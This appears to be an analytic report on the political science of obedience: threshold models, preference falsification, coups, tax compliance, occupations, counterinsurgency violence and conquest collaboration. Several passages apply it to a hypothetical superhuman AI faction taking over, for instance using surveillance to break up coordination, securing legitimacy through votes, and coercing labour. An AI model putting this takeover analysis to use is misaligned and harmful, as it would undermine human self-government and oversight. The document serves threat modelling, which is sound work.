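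Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows this way until all 100 people have joined.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The instigator breaks the window as before, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The other 99 people are the same as in the first crowd. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

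The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The riot stops growing when r = F(r), which happens at 100 per cent in the first crowd and 1 per cent in the second.

The same reasoning applies to strikes, and could apply to desertion or a refusal to pay taxes. So a population's quiet is poor evidence that it is contented, and the quiet may not last. If any other member of the second crowd had broken a window by accident, there would have been two rioters, the two people with threshold 2 would have joined, and everyone else would have followed.

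Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran helps to explain where they come from and why people misjudge one another's. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. Dissent carries an outward penalty, such as arrest or the loss of a job, which falls as more people join the opposition. Pretending to support the government causes inner discomfort, which is greater for people who dislike the government more. As *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* explains, a person's threshold is the point at which the penalty for joining the opposition drops below the discomfort of pretending.

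If a teacher who loathes the ruler keeps his portrait on her classroom wall, her colleagues may take her for a supporter and keep theirs up too. Their portraits then lead her to think that they support him. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applied this idea to the East European revolutions of 1989. He argued that people who hid their opinions had given governments they privately despised an "aura of invincibility" and had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow explosively.

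This is a plausible explanation of why the revolutions took almost everyone by surprise, but it is hard to test. Hidden opinions are difficult to measure before a government falls, and afterwards people have an obvious reason to claim that they had opposed the old regime all along. Some rulers really are popular, so a quiet population is not always secretly hostile.

People may know that their neighbours are unhappy and still fail to act together, because they disagree about what the ruler has done wrong. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler could survive opposition from either the merchants or the farmers, but not both. He seizes the merchants' warehouses and gives some of the grain to the farmers, who decide that the merchants deserved it. When he later takes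 the farmers' land, the merchants feel no obligation to help.

If both groups had agreed beforehand that taking property without a trial was a violation they would both resist, whoever the victim was, the ruler would expect to face them together and would have a reason not to try. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, because officials respect it out of self-interest. A constitution can help by stating the limit publicly, but people also have to be willing to defend it when someone else is the victim, which is hard if they are profiting from the abuse.

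People might find it harder to coordinate against an AI ruler than against a human one. In many countries, they would recognise a president who refused to leave office as a usurper. They might disagree about an AI system that began by advising the finance ministry, then drafted the budget, and after some years was making decisions that no minister dared to change. If they could not agree on when it had gone too far, they would find it hard to resist at the same time.

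### Legitimacy as a signal

People in these situations base their actions heavily on what they expect others to do, so legitimacy can matter even to those who don't like the ruler. Suppose two people claim to be president and send a customs officer opposite orders. She could lose her job or worse if she backs the loser, so she wants to know which of them her colleagues will obey. A court ruling or a swearing-in ceremony can settle the matter even if she doesn't like the winner, as long as she expects her colleagues to go by it and they expect the same of her.

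Military coups offer some evidence that people choose sides in this way. For *Seizing Power*, Singh drew on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and bound to win. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that this choice is difficult because soldiers on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and guessing wrong is very dangerous.

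Plotters therefore try to influence senior officers' guesses by bluffing them into thinking that most of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A radio broadcast is better for this than private telephone calls, because every officer who hears it knows that the others have probably heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh's argument draws heavily on Michael Chwe's work on it, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

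The interviews warrant caution, because officers may prefer to remember themselves as prudent rather than partisan, and plotters who look as if they are in control often are. Soldiers in a coup also have to decide within hours, whereas a tax official may have years. Still, the interviews suggest that a claimant can win the obedience of armed men who do not much care for him.

Believing that a ruler has a right to be obeyed is different from believing that others will obey him. The two beliefs usually go together, partly because people expect others to obey a ruler whose title many of them take seriously. But a title can keep securing obedience after most people have privately stopped believing in it, as long as they don't realise that others have stopped too. A claimant with few admirers may therefore gain a great deal from a recognised title. Without one, even a popular claimant may find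 that his supporters are all waiting for someone else to act first.

A superhuman faction that still needed human officials might, for the same reason, care more about a parliamentary vote in its favour than about its popularity. Each official would learn from the vote what to expect from the others. The vote could also discourage resistance among people whose help the faction did not need.

### If a ruler could listen to private talk

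AI could let a ruler monitor far more private conversation than any human police force could. In selectorate theory, this would help a new leader most. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that leaders take years to learn which supporters are most attached to them, and that the coalition is relatively unstable until then because its members fear losing their places. Autocrats who survive the first few years usually last a long time. A leader who could listen in would learn much sooner who was loyal, and would also hear about a challenger's offers.

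Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader is in power, so a leader who became secure sooner might cut them sooner. But she would have to be careful with what she learned, because supporters who found out that she was about to drop them would have little to lose by joining the challenger.

A ruler who knew everyone's threshold could stop Granovetter's riot by dealing with very few people. Removing the person whose threshold is 1 would stop the riot at one rioter, and removing the person whose threshold is 50 would stop it at 50. A bribe or a well-timed job in another city would be enough, without an arrest. Monitoring might also make people more cautious, and if it raised every threshold in the original crowd by just one, nobody would break the first window. Real thresholds are less stable, however, and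 arresting a well-liked person might lower them.

Monitoring would also make Kuran's revolutions much less surprising, at least to the ruler. The East European leaders of 1989 were as surprised as anyone. A ruler with access to private conversations could find out how much people disliked it while they remained ignorant of one another's opinions. But once people knew about the monitoring, they would guard their words at home too, and the ruler would have to infer their opinions from something other than what they said. They would probably also resent being monitored. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in an interview on Mounk's Substack, that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so is a burden. The burden would presumably be greater for someone who could not speak freely even to a husband or wife. People might therefore be quieter, but turn on the ruler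 sooner if the monitoring visibly failed.

In Weingast's model, the ruler could use what it overheard to choose its victims. It could learn which abuses against the merchants the farmers would tolerate, and break up any attempt by the two groups to agree on a common limit. It could do much less about a limit they had already agreed on. If everyone learned at school that no government may cancel an election, people would recognise the violation without having to discuss it privately first.

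## What willing compliance saves a ruler, and what force can extract without it

A ruler can stay in power even if most people dislike it, but it may also want their taxes or labor. If they are unwilling, it has to pay to enforce tax collection and supervise workers. Willing subjects save it these expenses. The savings depend on what the ruler wants from its subjects and how much it costs to use force. Wartime occupations and counterinsurgencies offer some evidence about both.

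### Why people pay taxes they could dodge

The American political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that because no tax office can check everyone, rulers rely heavily on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay even though they have a fair chance of getting away with evasion. The compliance is only "quasi" voluntary because the government punishes the evaders it catches.

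A shopkeeper who takes cash could easily hide a third of her sales. She may declare them anyway if the government has repaired the road as it promised, and if she believes that the shopkeeper across the street is declaring his. If he cheats openly and nobody fines him, she will start to feel like a fool. Fining him recovers his tax and also keeps her paying. So this kind of willingness depends on some coercion, but the government can limit that coercion to the minority who cheat.

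Whether the shopkeeper consents, in this report's sense, depends on the penalty for dishonesty. If it is a modest fine, she could have refused and borne it, but if she could lose the shop, it is hard to say how much of her honesty is willing.

*Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) describes a government as trustworthy if it keeps its promises, makes and enforces decisions fairly by the standards of the time and place, and shows that it can and will punish free-riders. People may still not regard such a government as legitimate, because they also have to accept the justification for who holds power and for what the government does with it. Levi considers trustworthiness at best a necessary condition for believing that a government is legitimate. A superhuman faction might therefore keep every promise, tax everyone by the same rules, and collect a good deal of money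 from people who thought it had no right to govern them.

Levi's *Legitimating beliefs* tested part of this theory with data from developing countries in Africa. Where government was more effective and people thought it fairer, they were more willing to defer to the tax authorities. This is evidence about people's sense of obligation, not about how much tax they paid.

### Tyler's evidence from Chicago

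Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2009) argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* that people who see their government as legitimate are more likely to pay taxes and enlist when the law requires it, and to volunteer for things it does not require. Tyler, a psychologist, produced much of the evidence that legitimacy affects everyday obedience.

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in the spring of 1984. Interviewers asked them about the police and the courts, any recent dealings with either, and how far they kept to the law. A year later, they interviewed a random 804 of them again, so Tyler could check whether people whose attitudes had changed had also changed their behaviour. *Obeying the Law in America* reports that compliance depended on whether people saw the authorities as legitimate and whether they thought the law morally right. The risk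 of punishment seemed to matter much less. Tyler also found that people judged the authorities largely by whether the police and judges had treated them fairly, and not just by whether they had got the result they wanted.

It is harder to show that fair treatment causes obedience. Someone brought up to respect rules might both think well of judges and park legally. People who often break the law also meet the police more often, and in worse circumstances, so their behaviour could be shaping their opinions. The second round of interviews helps account for stable differences between people, but not for events that change attitudes and behaviour together, such as getting a steady job. Only 291 of those interviewed in the second year had had the kind of recent experience with the authorities that Tyler wanted to examine. They were also reporting their own lawbreaking to a stranger on the telephone,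 so some may have understated it.

In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler compared legitimacy with the risk of being caught, the police's success in fighting crime, and how fairly they distributed their services. Legitimacy was again strongly associated with compliance and cooperation, but this was also survey research, so it has the same difficulty establishing cause.

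These results may also apply poorly to a conqueror because people in Chicago had little to fear from the police over a parking space or a dropped wrapper. Fear unsurprisingly explained little of their behaviour, but it might explain much more under a ruler that caught nearly every offender and punished them severely.

Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating people through threats can weaken their commitment to the rules and to the authorities. If so, a ruler who turns to force has to use it on some people who would previously have complied without it.

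### What a willing subject is worth

A simple model can illustrate how the value of willingness depends on the cost of force. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a ruler has N subjects, each of whom owes a tax of q. A share c of them pay willingly, and the ruler has to spend k on compelling each of the others. Everyone pays in the end, so the ruler's net yield is:

Nq − (1 − c)Nk

Suppose a million subjects owe a ruler 10 each, and compelling one of them to pay costs 8. If only a fifth pay willingly, the ruler collects 10 million, spends 6.4 million on compelling the rest, and keeps 3.6 million. If nine tenths pay willingly, the ruler keeps 9.2 million. The ruler should therefore be willing to spend up to 5.6 million, or 5.6 per subject, on better courts and roads if they would bring about that change.

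If new technology cuts the cost of compelling a person to 0.1, the same rise in willingness increases the yield only from 9.92 million to 9.99 million. The ruler should then spend at most 0.07 per subject on winning people over. Its subjects may value fair treatment as much as before, but the ruler has almost no financial reason to provide it.

Force can also be too expensive to use. If it cost 12 to extract a tax of 10, a ruler who looked only at the immediate return would leave refusers alone. But the shopkeeper would then see her neighbour avoid the tax without being punished, and the share of willing payers would fall. In the model, c and k are separate numbers, although in practice each can affect the other. The cost of compelling one refuser probably also depends on how many there are. A bailiff can take a cow from the only farmer in the village who has not paid, but may need soldiers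 if the whole village is hiding its cattle.

The model's most important omission is the difference in quality between forced and willing contributions. Ignoring it is reasonable for silver coins, but people who work unwillingly can work badly. They may break tools, keep useful knowledge to themselves, or follow orders they can see will not work. Suppose the million subjects owe labour instead of tax, and an unwilling worker produces half as much as a willing one. Even if compulsion uses up just 0.1 per unwilling worker, raising the willing share from a fifth to nine tenths increases the yield from 5.92 million to 9.49 million. Nearly all of the gain comes from better work. Easy coercion therefore makes consent worthless only for contributions that are just as good when forced.

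### Running other people's factories

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit modern industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate, even though their economies depend on many skilled people doing their jobs properly. He examined several twentieth-century occupations and empires, including Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

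In some ways, industry makes a population easier to control. A peasant who refuses to work for an invader can perhaps live on what he grows, but a steelworker needs wages and his city needs trains to bring it food and coal, so whoever controls the payroll and the railway can put pressure on him. Liberman argued that an occupier had more such means of control in more developed societies, and that people there had stronger reasons to collaborate.

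The occupation of the Ruhr shows that refusing to cooperate can hurt an occupier, but also that the refusal may not last. French and Belgian troops entered the region in January 1923 to collect reparations, mainly coal, that Germany had failed to deliver. When the German government called on people to stop cooperating, miners and railway workers did so, and coal deliveries collapsed. But the strikers needed to eat, and the government supported them largely by printing money, which sped up an inflation that was already ruining the currency. The government called off the resistance in September, and the mine owners then agreed to resume deliveries.

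Occupied France shows how much a victor can take with few people of its own. Under the armistice of 1940, France had to pay the costs of the German occupation, which Germany set at 400 million francs a day, far more than its troops there cost. Historians' estimates vary, but the payments were roughly a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and more in 1943. Apart from the garrison, the German military administration had only one or two thousand officials, and it left most of the work to the French state. The French finance ministry raised the money by taxing, borrowing and having the Bank of France create it, and the French police kept order.

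In the model's terms, k was low for Germany because French officials did much of the work of compelling other French people. Many of those officials served the Vichy government because they thought it was the lawful government of France. Others needed their salaries, or feared that the Germans would do the job more brutally. Germany therefore got its money without the French public's consent, but it relied on both force and the obedience that an existing government could still command. Many earlier conquerors had used local allies in the same way. A faction that destroyed the local government would have had to replace it.

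Occupiers sometimes plunder an economy instead of keeping it running. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, Germany had to choose between plundering the countries it had conquered and using their economies to produce what it needed. Both racism and economic need influenced the choice, which varied by country and changed during the war. Plunder requires much less cooperation, because soldiers can load a lathe onto a train without local help. But they can take the lathe only once, and someone still has to operate it after it arrives.

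Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* describes Liberman's answer as a firm yes, but so heavily qualified as to be "almost abstract". He claims only that invaders can use seized industrial economies for their own purposes. What they gain may still not be worth the war. It is also unclear how long an occupier could have kept taking so much from a country like France, since the German occupation lasted only four years and its demands on French people were becoming harder to enforce by the end.

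### Counting coal and judging ideas

Germany also took workers. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in the German economy, most of them under compulsion. They dug coal, brought in harvests and made weapons. Germany treated many of them brutally, especially those from Poland and the Soviet Union, and large numbers died.

Forced labour is easiest to extract when an overseer can measure the result. He can count the tubs of coal a miner fills and withhold food if there are too few. He needs to know little about mining, and the miner's attitude makes little difference to the coal. Work on a weapon is harder to check, because a bad weld may look like a good one until the weapon fails. The overseer can hire more inspectors, but this raises the cost of compulsion.

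Inventive work is even harder to extract by force. If a captive engineer says that a new engine can't be made any lighter, a guard can't tell whether he is lying, mistaken or right. Even the engineer may not know what he could have thought of if he had wanted to. An employer who wants good ideas generally has to give people a reason to look for them.

A ruler can also get inventive work from people who are not free and never agreed to work for it, if it combines threats with rewards and they care about the result. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Soviet secret police ran design bureaus staffed by imprisoned scientists and engineers, including Andrei Tupolev, who designed a successful bomber there. These prisoners got better food and conditions than people in the labour camps, could be sent back to the camps if they disappointed, and could hope that good work would win their release. Many of them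 also wanted their country to win the war.

Compelling people to work can also create opponents. In February 1943, Vichy began to conscript young men for labour in Germany. Those called up had to break the law to stay at home, even if they had quietly put up with the occupation until then. Hundreds of thousands went, but many others hid, and some of those joined armed resistance groups in the countryside.

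A superhuman faction would be well placed to avoid the main weakness of forced labour. It would need people's ideas less than a human ruler does. It might instead want people to carry, clean, drive and repair things until it had machines to do so, and it could often measure this work. It might also understand the work well enough to recognise a bad weld or a false excuse. Skilled repairs would probably be the hardest work to force. An electrician who has looked after the same substation for twenty years may know things about it that nobody has written down, and the faction could not easily punish her for failing to mention something it did not know she knew.

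### Does violence against civilians work?

The threats described so far depend on people being able to avoid punishment by obeying. If soldiers burn the houses of people who hide rebels, a farmer has a reason not to hide one. But if they burn every house in the valley, obeying does not protect him, and he may be safer with the rebels. Political scientists call this second kind of violence indiscriminate, because it strikes people for where they live or what group they belong to, regardless of what they have done.

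Palestinian opinion during the second intifada, an uprising in the early 2000s, seems to fit this distinction. Peace Science Digest's *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire* summarises research by Freedman and Klor on Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses. Political attitudes in a district became more radical when Israel demolished houses as a precaution, regardless of what the occupants had done, but demolitions to punish particular people had no clear effect on public opinion.

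*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found that Russian shelling reduced insurgent attacks in Chechnya, where Russian forces fought separatist and Islamist rebels. Many scholars had concluded that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive. The study examined 159 artillery strikes on towns and villages from two Russian bases between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

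The strikes were useful for research because they seemed close to random. One base followed a doctrine of firing at irregular intervals, on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. Most of the fire from the other base came from accidents or drunken soldiers. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled at the time, matching them on factors such as population, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and recent Russian raids. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people where a shell killed one inhabitant in June 2005, with Guni, a poor mountain village of 710.

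He then compared the ninety days before each strike with the ninety days after it. Rebel attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The difference of about half an attack per village is a reduction of 24 per cent. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, as they might have if the rebels had moved. Lyall argues that shelling showed villagers that the rebels could not protect them, and that villagers then pressed the rebels to stop drawing fire.

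Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) doubted that this pattern of fire was random. If the gunners had their own reasons for choosing one village over another, the paired villages might have differed in ways Lyall could not see. Lyall warned against drawing conclusions about a war's outcome from ninety-day periods. He also could not say whether the Russians would have done better by trying to win people over, since they had not tried it.

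Two studies of American bombing in South Vietnam reached the opposite conclusion. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. American officers had rated how far the government or the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled each one. The study compares hamlets that had the same rating in July, separating those that American aircraft bombed within two kilometres of in September from the rest. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of the bombed ones were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

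The Americans chose to bomb places where the Viet Cong was strong, and it might have kept those places even without the bombing. Kocher and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. They matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, much as Lyall had done. They also used the July and August ratings to predict which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September, then estimated the effect of this predicted bombing while holding the September rating constant. Both methods suggested that bombing had helped the Viet Cong.

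Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, were not persuaded by the second method, because the Viet Cong's strength in July could have affected its strength in December in ways unrelated to bombing. For a better comparison, they used the way an American computer rounded hamlets' security scores. The computer combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score between 1 and 5, but printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet that scored 3.49 therefore appeared as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, though they were almost equally secure. The air force used the printed scores to plan strikes, and hamlets just below the cut-off were more likely to be bombed. In a trial period in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them, falling just below a cut-off had no effect.

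The estimated effects were large. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38 per cent had one. It raised the chance of an insurgent attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. The Americans had hoped that overwhelming force would show villagers who was in charge, but the bombing made the local government they were fighting for 25 points less likely to collect taxes.

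Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other put more effort into living among villagers, protecting them and paying for local development. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there had better opinions of the Americans and of their own government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results.

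### Why Chechnya and Vietnam might differ

Lyall counted attacks, whereas Kocher and colleagues measured control. They point out that rebels may have no need to attack in a village they already control completely, so a fall in attacks could mean that the government is gaining control or losing it. But this difference in measures can't fully explain the studies' conflicting results, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased attacks as well.

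Kocher and colleagues suggest that the rebels' organisation also mattered. Chechen fighters belonged to small groups mostly based in their own villages, where angry neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the district, so a frightened village had much less influence over it. If this is right, violence against civilians works only where the civilians can restrain the people the ruler wants to stop.

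The amount of violence may matter too. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that repression provokes more rebellion up to a threshold and suppresses it beyond that. Below the threshold, the rebels can replace their losses, and the government's brutality helps them recruit. Above it, they lose people faster than they can replace them. Civilians who care mainly about survival then side with the government, even if it has killed more civilians than the rebels have.

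Zhukov's data on Chechnya cover 14 districts between 2000 and 2012. One version of his model predicts less than one rebel attack in a district the month after the government carried out no violent operations there. The prediction rises to 18 attacks after a month with 100 operations, then falls back to less than one after a month with 250. The average was only 17 operations a month, so the falling part of the curve depends on a few very violent months. Zhukov found the same rise and fall in most of the 71 other countries he examined, though the share ranged from 60 to 96 per cent depending on the dataset and method.

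According to Zhukov, many governments do not reach the threshold because they lack the means or because laws or moral norms restrain them. A superhuman faction might have no such scruples. Dell and Querubin note that the United States did not use its nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that their results cannot show what violence on that scale would have done. The evidence that bombing backfires therefore comes from governments that limited their violence, and it gives little reassurance about a ruler that would not.

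But a faction might not need to kill on such a scale. Zhukov found that governments with many secret police agencies reached their thresholds at lower levels of violence, in one estimate 5.7 standard deviations above the monthly average instead of 11.5. He plausibly explains that a government that knows who its opponents are can punish them and leave everyone else alone, which restores the farmer's reason to obey, though such governments may also differ from others in many ways. He also argues that a government that wins through repression has to keep the apparatus in place, because opponents may return once it is gone.

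The hatred can also last. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) combined 172 quantitative studies from more than 50 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence were consistently more hostile to their former enemies and more attached to their own side, regardless of how long ago the war had ended. Barceló found no sign that violence made people more trusting in general. If a faction terrorised a city into surrender, it would later find it much harder to get the city's electricians to volunteer what they knew about the substations. If it only wanted the city to stay quiet, the residents' hatred would do it little harm unless they found a way to act on it.

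## How conquerors won local elites and populations

Invaders who lack the means to terrorise everyone need local people to do much of the ruling, as French officials did for Germany after 1940. Conquerors have often found such people easily, because in most places someone already feared a neighbour more than the invaders, or wanted a throne he could not win alone, and would help the invaders in return for their support.

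### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on such trades. In a 1972 essay, he asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had controlled the large and varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, he answered that Europeans relied on local collaborators to take power and to keep it, and that collaborators also had a part in the empires' eventual collapse. Attard (2022) writes in *Informal Empire* that the idea also accounted for British influence in countries that Britain never formally ruled.

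Suppose a European governor with a few hundred soldiers wants to rule a province of half a million people. He does not know who owns which field, how much a village can pay or which families are feuding. A local prince knows these things, or employs people who do. The prince can also supply troops, grain for the garrison, warnings of trouble and a working tax office. If he recognises the governor's rule by bowing to him in public, his subjects learn that their neighbours are likely to obey the governor.

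In return, the governor can offer the prince soldiers to use against his rivals, a secure title, a share of the taxes or access to trade. These may cost the governor very little. If two brothers with equal armies are fighting over a throne, a hundred musketeers may decide the matter, and the winner will know whom he has to thank. (The British later governed much of India through princes.)

Robinson saw that an intermediary had to keep two bargains, one with the Europeans and one with his own people. A chief who demanded too much from his villages on the governor's behalf could lose his following, which made him useless to the governor. Europeans therefore had a reason to leave him something to give his followers. Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial states lost touch with their subjects by replacing chiefs with bureaucrats in the late nineteenth century, and they count this among the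 main causes of decolonisation.

They also think that Robinson paid too much attention to elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. A prince might benefit from a bargain that harmed his peasants. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to compel it. European agents often coerced local representatives into giving testimonials of consent, which the agents could show to rival powers and to their own governments. A chief's mark on a treaty is therefore weak evidence that he could have refused to sign.

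Collaborators also did not have to believe in the people they served. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had long served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He worked for them even though he thought that their corruption was draining Bengal of its wealth and that they would never understand how to govern it.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire, which the Mexica people dominated from their island capital of Tenochtitlan, had several million inhabitants and received tribute from 489 communities. But it had never absorbed Tlaxcala, which Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes as an independent state that was surrounded by the Mexica's subjects and had lived with almost continuous warfare for decades.

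The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about two weeks before deciding that the Spaniards would make better allies than enemies. Cortés could offer them steel, horses and cannon against Tenochtitlan. He negotiated through Malintzin, a Nahuatl-speaking woman whom a Maya community had given to the Spaniards as a slave. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* notes her skill at turning enemies into allies and says that Tlaxcala's rulers offered their daughters in marriage to seal the agreement.

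According to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*, the Tlaxcalans had to accept Catholicism and the Spanish king, and in exchange could keep a separate identity and privileges that other peoples would not have. They later said that Cortés had also promised them several towns and freedom from tribute. Much of the evidence for these promises comes from people who wanted the Crown to honour them.

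The alliance mattered most in the summer of 1520. Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan, taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to govern through him. After Spaniards massacred a group of nobles at a festival, the Mexica turned to a new leader and drove the invaders out of the city with heavy losses. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose rulers could have killed them but took them in.

By May 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards were attacking Tenochtitlan beside 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors. Even on the lower figure, only about one attacker in eighty was a Spaniard. These estimates appear in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay that uses the conquests to think about AI.

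The allies also kept the Spaniards alive. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo, another early ally, wrote in its *Letter to the King of Spain* that the city's people had fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried their wounded, and given them wood and pitch for the boats that attacked the island. The council wanted a favour and had good reason to exaggerate, but it named the surviving conquerors as witnesses.

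After Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, the Spaniards took control of the whole region, including their allies' land, in violation of treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala did better than most. The Crown did not hand Tlaxcalans over to a private Spanish lord, and Tlaxcala kept its own council. But it had to pay the Crown a yearly tribute in maize, and according to Huejotzingo's council, the Spaniards burned or hanged Tlaxcalan nobles who resisted Christianity.

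### Pizarro, the Incas and their subjects

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Disease had already spread through the empire, and Atahualpa had just beaten his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca, where they ambushed his retinue and captured him.

For months, people obeyed the orders Atahualpa gave from captivity and brought in a huge ransom of gold and silver. His commanders held back from attacking, probably in part because they feared for his life. In Mexico, a captive emperor had lost his value once his subjects were willing to follow someone else. Atahualpa seems to have understood this danger, because he had Huáscar killed before the Spaniards could use him.

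After the Spaniards executed Atahualpa in 1533, Pizarro could tell Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco, the capital, that he had rid them of their enemy. He recognised Manco Inca, a young prince from their side, as emperor. Meanwhile, the Spaniards held out the prospect of freedom from Inca power to peoples whom the Incas had conquered. One such people, the Cañari from what is now Ecuador, had suffered terribly at Atahualpa's hands. Pizarro's allies thus had incompatible hopes for the empire, but he did not have to disappoint any of them until he was strong enough to do so.

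*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that give the Spaniards' Indigenous allies a much larger part than older histories did. Thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied the Spanish commander Sebastián de Belalcázar, and Andean soldiers fought for several Spanish factions. Andean noblewomen made strategic marriages with prominent Spaniards, amid a great deal of sexual violence. The Wanka, a people of the central highlands, recorded on knotted cords the food, porters and soldiers they had provided. About 25 years later, their lords took these records to a Spanish court in Lima and asked for compensation.

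The Spaniards insulted and robbed Manco despite his title. He escaped in 1536, raised a large army and besieged Cuzco. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city, where Cañari and other Andean fighters helped defend the Spaniards. The Spaniards crowned his half-brother Paullu in his place. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains, and his successors held out there until 1572, when the viceroy Francisco de Toledo had the last of them executed.

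Paullu received estates and a coat of arms for his loyalty, but he did not get an empire to rule. The Cañari who stayed in Cuzco served as guards and did not have to pay tribute. Most other Andeans, including many whose leaders had helped Pizarro, faced forced resettlement and labour in the mines.

### The Qing and the officials of the Ming

The Manchus, a people from the north-east of what is now China, numbered well under a million when their Qing dynasty set out to rule more than a hundred million Chinese. They too arrived during someone else's war. In April 1644, a rebel army under Li Zicheng took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general, was guarding the pass between the Manchus and the capital. Caught between two enemies, he sided with the Manchus, let them through and helped them defeat Li.

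The Manchu regent, Dorgon, announced that the Qing had come to avenge the dead Ming emperor. They gave him an imperial burial, cancelled some unpopular taxes and invited Ming officials to keep their jobs. An official who accepted could tell himself that he was punishing his master's killers. But Ming princes were still alive in the south, and their supporters asked why the Qing did not give the throne back if they had come to avenge the emperor. Dorgon answered that the Qing had taken the empire from the rebels, not from the Ming.

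The Qing also revived the civil service examinations, which for centuries had been the most respected route to office. The first candidates sat the metropolitan examination under the new dynasty in 1646. Only a few hundred passed, but every educated family in Qing territory could again hope that a son would. In selectorate theory's terms, the dynasty needed a small number of officials and could choose them from a very large pool. Offering thousands of people a chance of office required little of the dynasty, and it gave scholars preparing for the next examination a reason to want the examinations to continue.

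Ming defectors did much of the fighting for the Qing. Chinese soldiers soon outnumbered Manchus in the Qing armies. Hong Chengchou, a Ming commander whom the Manchus had captured in 1642, organised much of the campaign to pacify the south.

The Qing nearly undid this work by ordering Chinese men to wear their hair like Manchu men, with the front of the head shaved and the rest in a braid. Dorgon first gave the order in 1644 but dropped it within weeks when they protested. In the summer of 1645, after Nanjing had surrendered, he issued it again and made refusal punishable by death. Jiangyin, a city near the Yangtze that had already accepted a Qing magistrate, revolted. It held out for about eighty days before Qing troops broke in and slaughtered its people.

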